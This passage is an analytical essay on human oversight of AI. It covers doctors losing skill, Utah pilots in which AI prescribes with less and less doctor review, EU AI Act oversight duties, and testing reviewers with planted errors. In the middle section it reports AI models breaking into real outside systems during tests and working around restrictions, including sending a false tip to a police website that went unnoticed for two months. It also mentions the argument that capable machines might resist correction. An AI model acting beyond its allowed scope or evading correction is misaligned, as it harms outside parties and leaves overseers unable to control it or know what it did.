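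People can also lose the skill they need to check a machine's work. A 2025 study at four Polish clinics looked at doctors who had become used to AI pointing out growths during colonoscopies. When they worked without it, they found precancerous growths in 22 per cent of examinations, compared with 28 per cent before the clinics introduced AI. The study was not a randomised trial, so other changes at the clinics could have contributed. If AI was the cause, using it may make doctors worse at catching its errors, which hospitals may be counting on them to do.

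### Stopping a machine in time

A person who can't judge a machine's work may still be able to switch it off, but only if they know something is wrong. Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt to hide what they had done. Meta and Google confirmed that their own models had also entered companies' systems during tests.

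In October Anthropic reported further unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to American government agencies. In most of these cases Claude worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic described the impact as minimal, but in one case a model sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, and the company took two months to detect and report it. An off switch would not have helped during that time, because nobody knew what the model had done.

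Speed makes this problem worse, as Norbert Wiener warned in 1960. An agent that acts once every ten seconds takes 360 actions an hour. Someone who reads its log in the evening can learn what it did and perhaps repair the damage, but can no longer prevent it.

The companies responded by limiting what agents can access and monitoring them more closely. Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Outside testers from METR and Redwood Research found that OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs when the testers began work in the summer. OpenAI now monitors every such run and every evaluation involving models at least as capable as its GPT-6 Astra.

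Cutting off access is more dependable than monitoring because it doesn't require anybody to understand what the model is doing. But it is harder to keep up outside a laboratory, since customers pay for agents that can use the internet. Monitoring lets the agent keep working, but it depends on a person or another AI recognising trouble quickly.

These incidents are weak evidence about superintelligence, because badly configured tests contributed to some of them and engineers can fix such faults. They are better evidence that companies don't always know what their models are doing. Better monitoring would be of little use if a machine could stop people from acting on what they see, and some argue that a capable machine would have reasons to resist correction.

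### A pilot that reduces oversight in stages

Regulators in Utah have agreed to a schedule on which doctors check less and less of an AI's work. In October 2026 the company Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in which AI prescribes acne treatments to adults without a doctor's visit. Patients answer questions and scan their faces with a phone. *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) reports that the system can choose only from pre-approved treatments applied to the skin and doesn't handle severe acne.

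ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) quotes the company's description of three stages of doctors' review. For the first 100 patients, two doctors approve every prescription before it goes out. In the next stage, for up to 500 patients, the AI prescribes directly and a doctor reviews every case afterwards. After that, a doctor reviews only a sample, plus any case that involves a side effect or that the system has passed on to a clinician.

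| Patients | What a doctor reviews | When |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 | Every prescription | Before the patient receives it |
| Up to 500 | Every prescription | Afterwards |
| Later patients | A sample, plus side effects and referred cases | Afterwards |

Accounts differ on how often the later reviews happen. ASCO AI in Oncology reports daily reviews in the middle stage and weekly reviews of a sample in the last. The company told patients to expect reviews at least weekly, and then monthly reviews of a 10 per cent sample. To move to the next stage, the company needs written approval from the state, 95 per cent agreement between the AI and doctors, and no serious harm to any patient.

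Even if none of 500 patients comes to serious harm, the true rate could still, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, be as high as about 0.6 per cent, or 60 people in every 10,000. Nolla's medical adviser said in KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* that the company had also tested the system on more than 10,000 cases beforehand. That is reassuring about its choice of treatment, but less so about what happens to patients afterwards.

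The later samples can measure how often the AI goes wrong, but they protect few patients. If it writes 2,000 prescriptions a month and 20 are mistakes, a 10 per cent sample would include about two of the mistakes. Over several months that is enough to estimate the error rate and perhaps to justify ending the pilot, but the other 18 patients each month would have to notice the problem themselves. This is a reasonable use of doctors' time for a cream that may irritate the skin, but it would be much harder to defend for a drug that can stop the heart.

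Agreement with doctors is also an awkward standard for a machine that might outdo them. In an earlier Utah pilot, Doctronic's AI renews prescriptions for chronic conditions. ICT&health's *AI autonomously prescribes drugs. Is it safe?* reports that doctors agreed with 91 per cent of its decisions to renew, and that the figure rose to 97 per cent after a second doctor reviewed the cases. The second doctor therefore seems to have sided with the AI in about two-thirds of the disputes. Nolla's 95 per cent threshold is between these figures, so a system with this record could pass or fail depending on how many doctors the company asks.

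The renewal pilot follows a similar schedule. According to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, doctors verify the first 250 renewals in each drug class, after which the company samples about 10 per cent. The consumer advocacy group Public Citizen objects in its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) that such designs make human review "episodic rather than continuous".

Utah's medical licensing board objected too. In April 2026, 11 of its 14 members signed a letter strongly recommending that the state suspend the renewal pilot, according to Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State’s Regulatory Sandbox Program*. The board had no power to suspend the pilot itself. The Utah Department of Commerce thanked the members the next day and tried to answer their concerns in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). The state has since approved further pilots, including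 Nolla's. According to KSL, the state involved board members in designing that one.

The price of Nolla's service may help explain why oversight decreases. The service starts at $4.99 a month. If a doctor's time costs $150 an hour, that would buy about two minutes a month, even if the company spent nothing on anything else. Continuous review by doctors would remove most of the saving that makes the service attractive.

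### What the law requires

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) makes Nolla fully responsible for monitoring the system and forbids it from using its terms of service to escape liability for physical, medical or legal harm. These terms give the company a financial reason to check carefully, and they avoid leaving the blame with a doctor who never saw the case, but they do not guarantee that anybody will see it. The law professor Sara Gerke told ASCO AI in Oncology that Utah can waive its own rules but not federal ones, and that it is unclear whether the system needs approval as a medical device.

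The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, such as those for screening job applicants or assessing creditworthiness. Companies that build these systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, disregard its output, stop it, and stay aware of the human tendency to trust machines too much. Organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority.

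With narrow exceptions, the Act does not require a person to approve each decision, so a schedule like Utah's might satisfy it if the risks were low enough. Nobody can yet say how strictly regulators will read "effectively". The duty was to apply from August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July postponed it to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other safety laws cover.

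### A real role or a formality

How often a person overrules a machine does not show whether their oversight is real. Someone who approves 99 cases out of 100 may be rubber-stamping them, or may be checking a machine that is right 99 per cent of the time. The silent approvals at the software company are similarly ambiguous, since some of those changes may have needed no comment.

An employer could test whether reviewers catch an AI's mistakes by slipping known errors into their queue. Airports test baggage screeners this way, by adding fake images of weapons to X-rays of passengers' bags. A radiologist who catches 45 of 50 planted errors is providing real oversight, even if they rarely overrule the AI in ordinary work. If they catch only five, their signature mainly serves to assign legal blame. In that case, the employer can give reviewers fewer cases, have them decide before they see the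 AI's answer, or stop presenting their review as a safeguard.

The overseer also needs the power to act on what they find. A reviewer who catches every planted error but loses a bonus for slowing things down will learn to let some through. The test should therefore record whether the reviewer noticed each error and whether they stopped it.

This method works only while people know the right answers, because they have to recognise a mistake in order to plant it. If a machine were better than every expert, the method would measure how well reviewers catch mistakes that experts understand, but not mistakes that only the machine could recognise. People could still direct such a machine where they can state what they want and a computer can check the result, as in a formal proof, or where they can limit what the machine can affect before it starts. Elsewhere they would have to trust its output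 or rely on another machine to check it.
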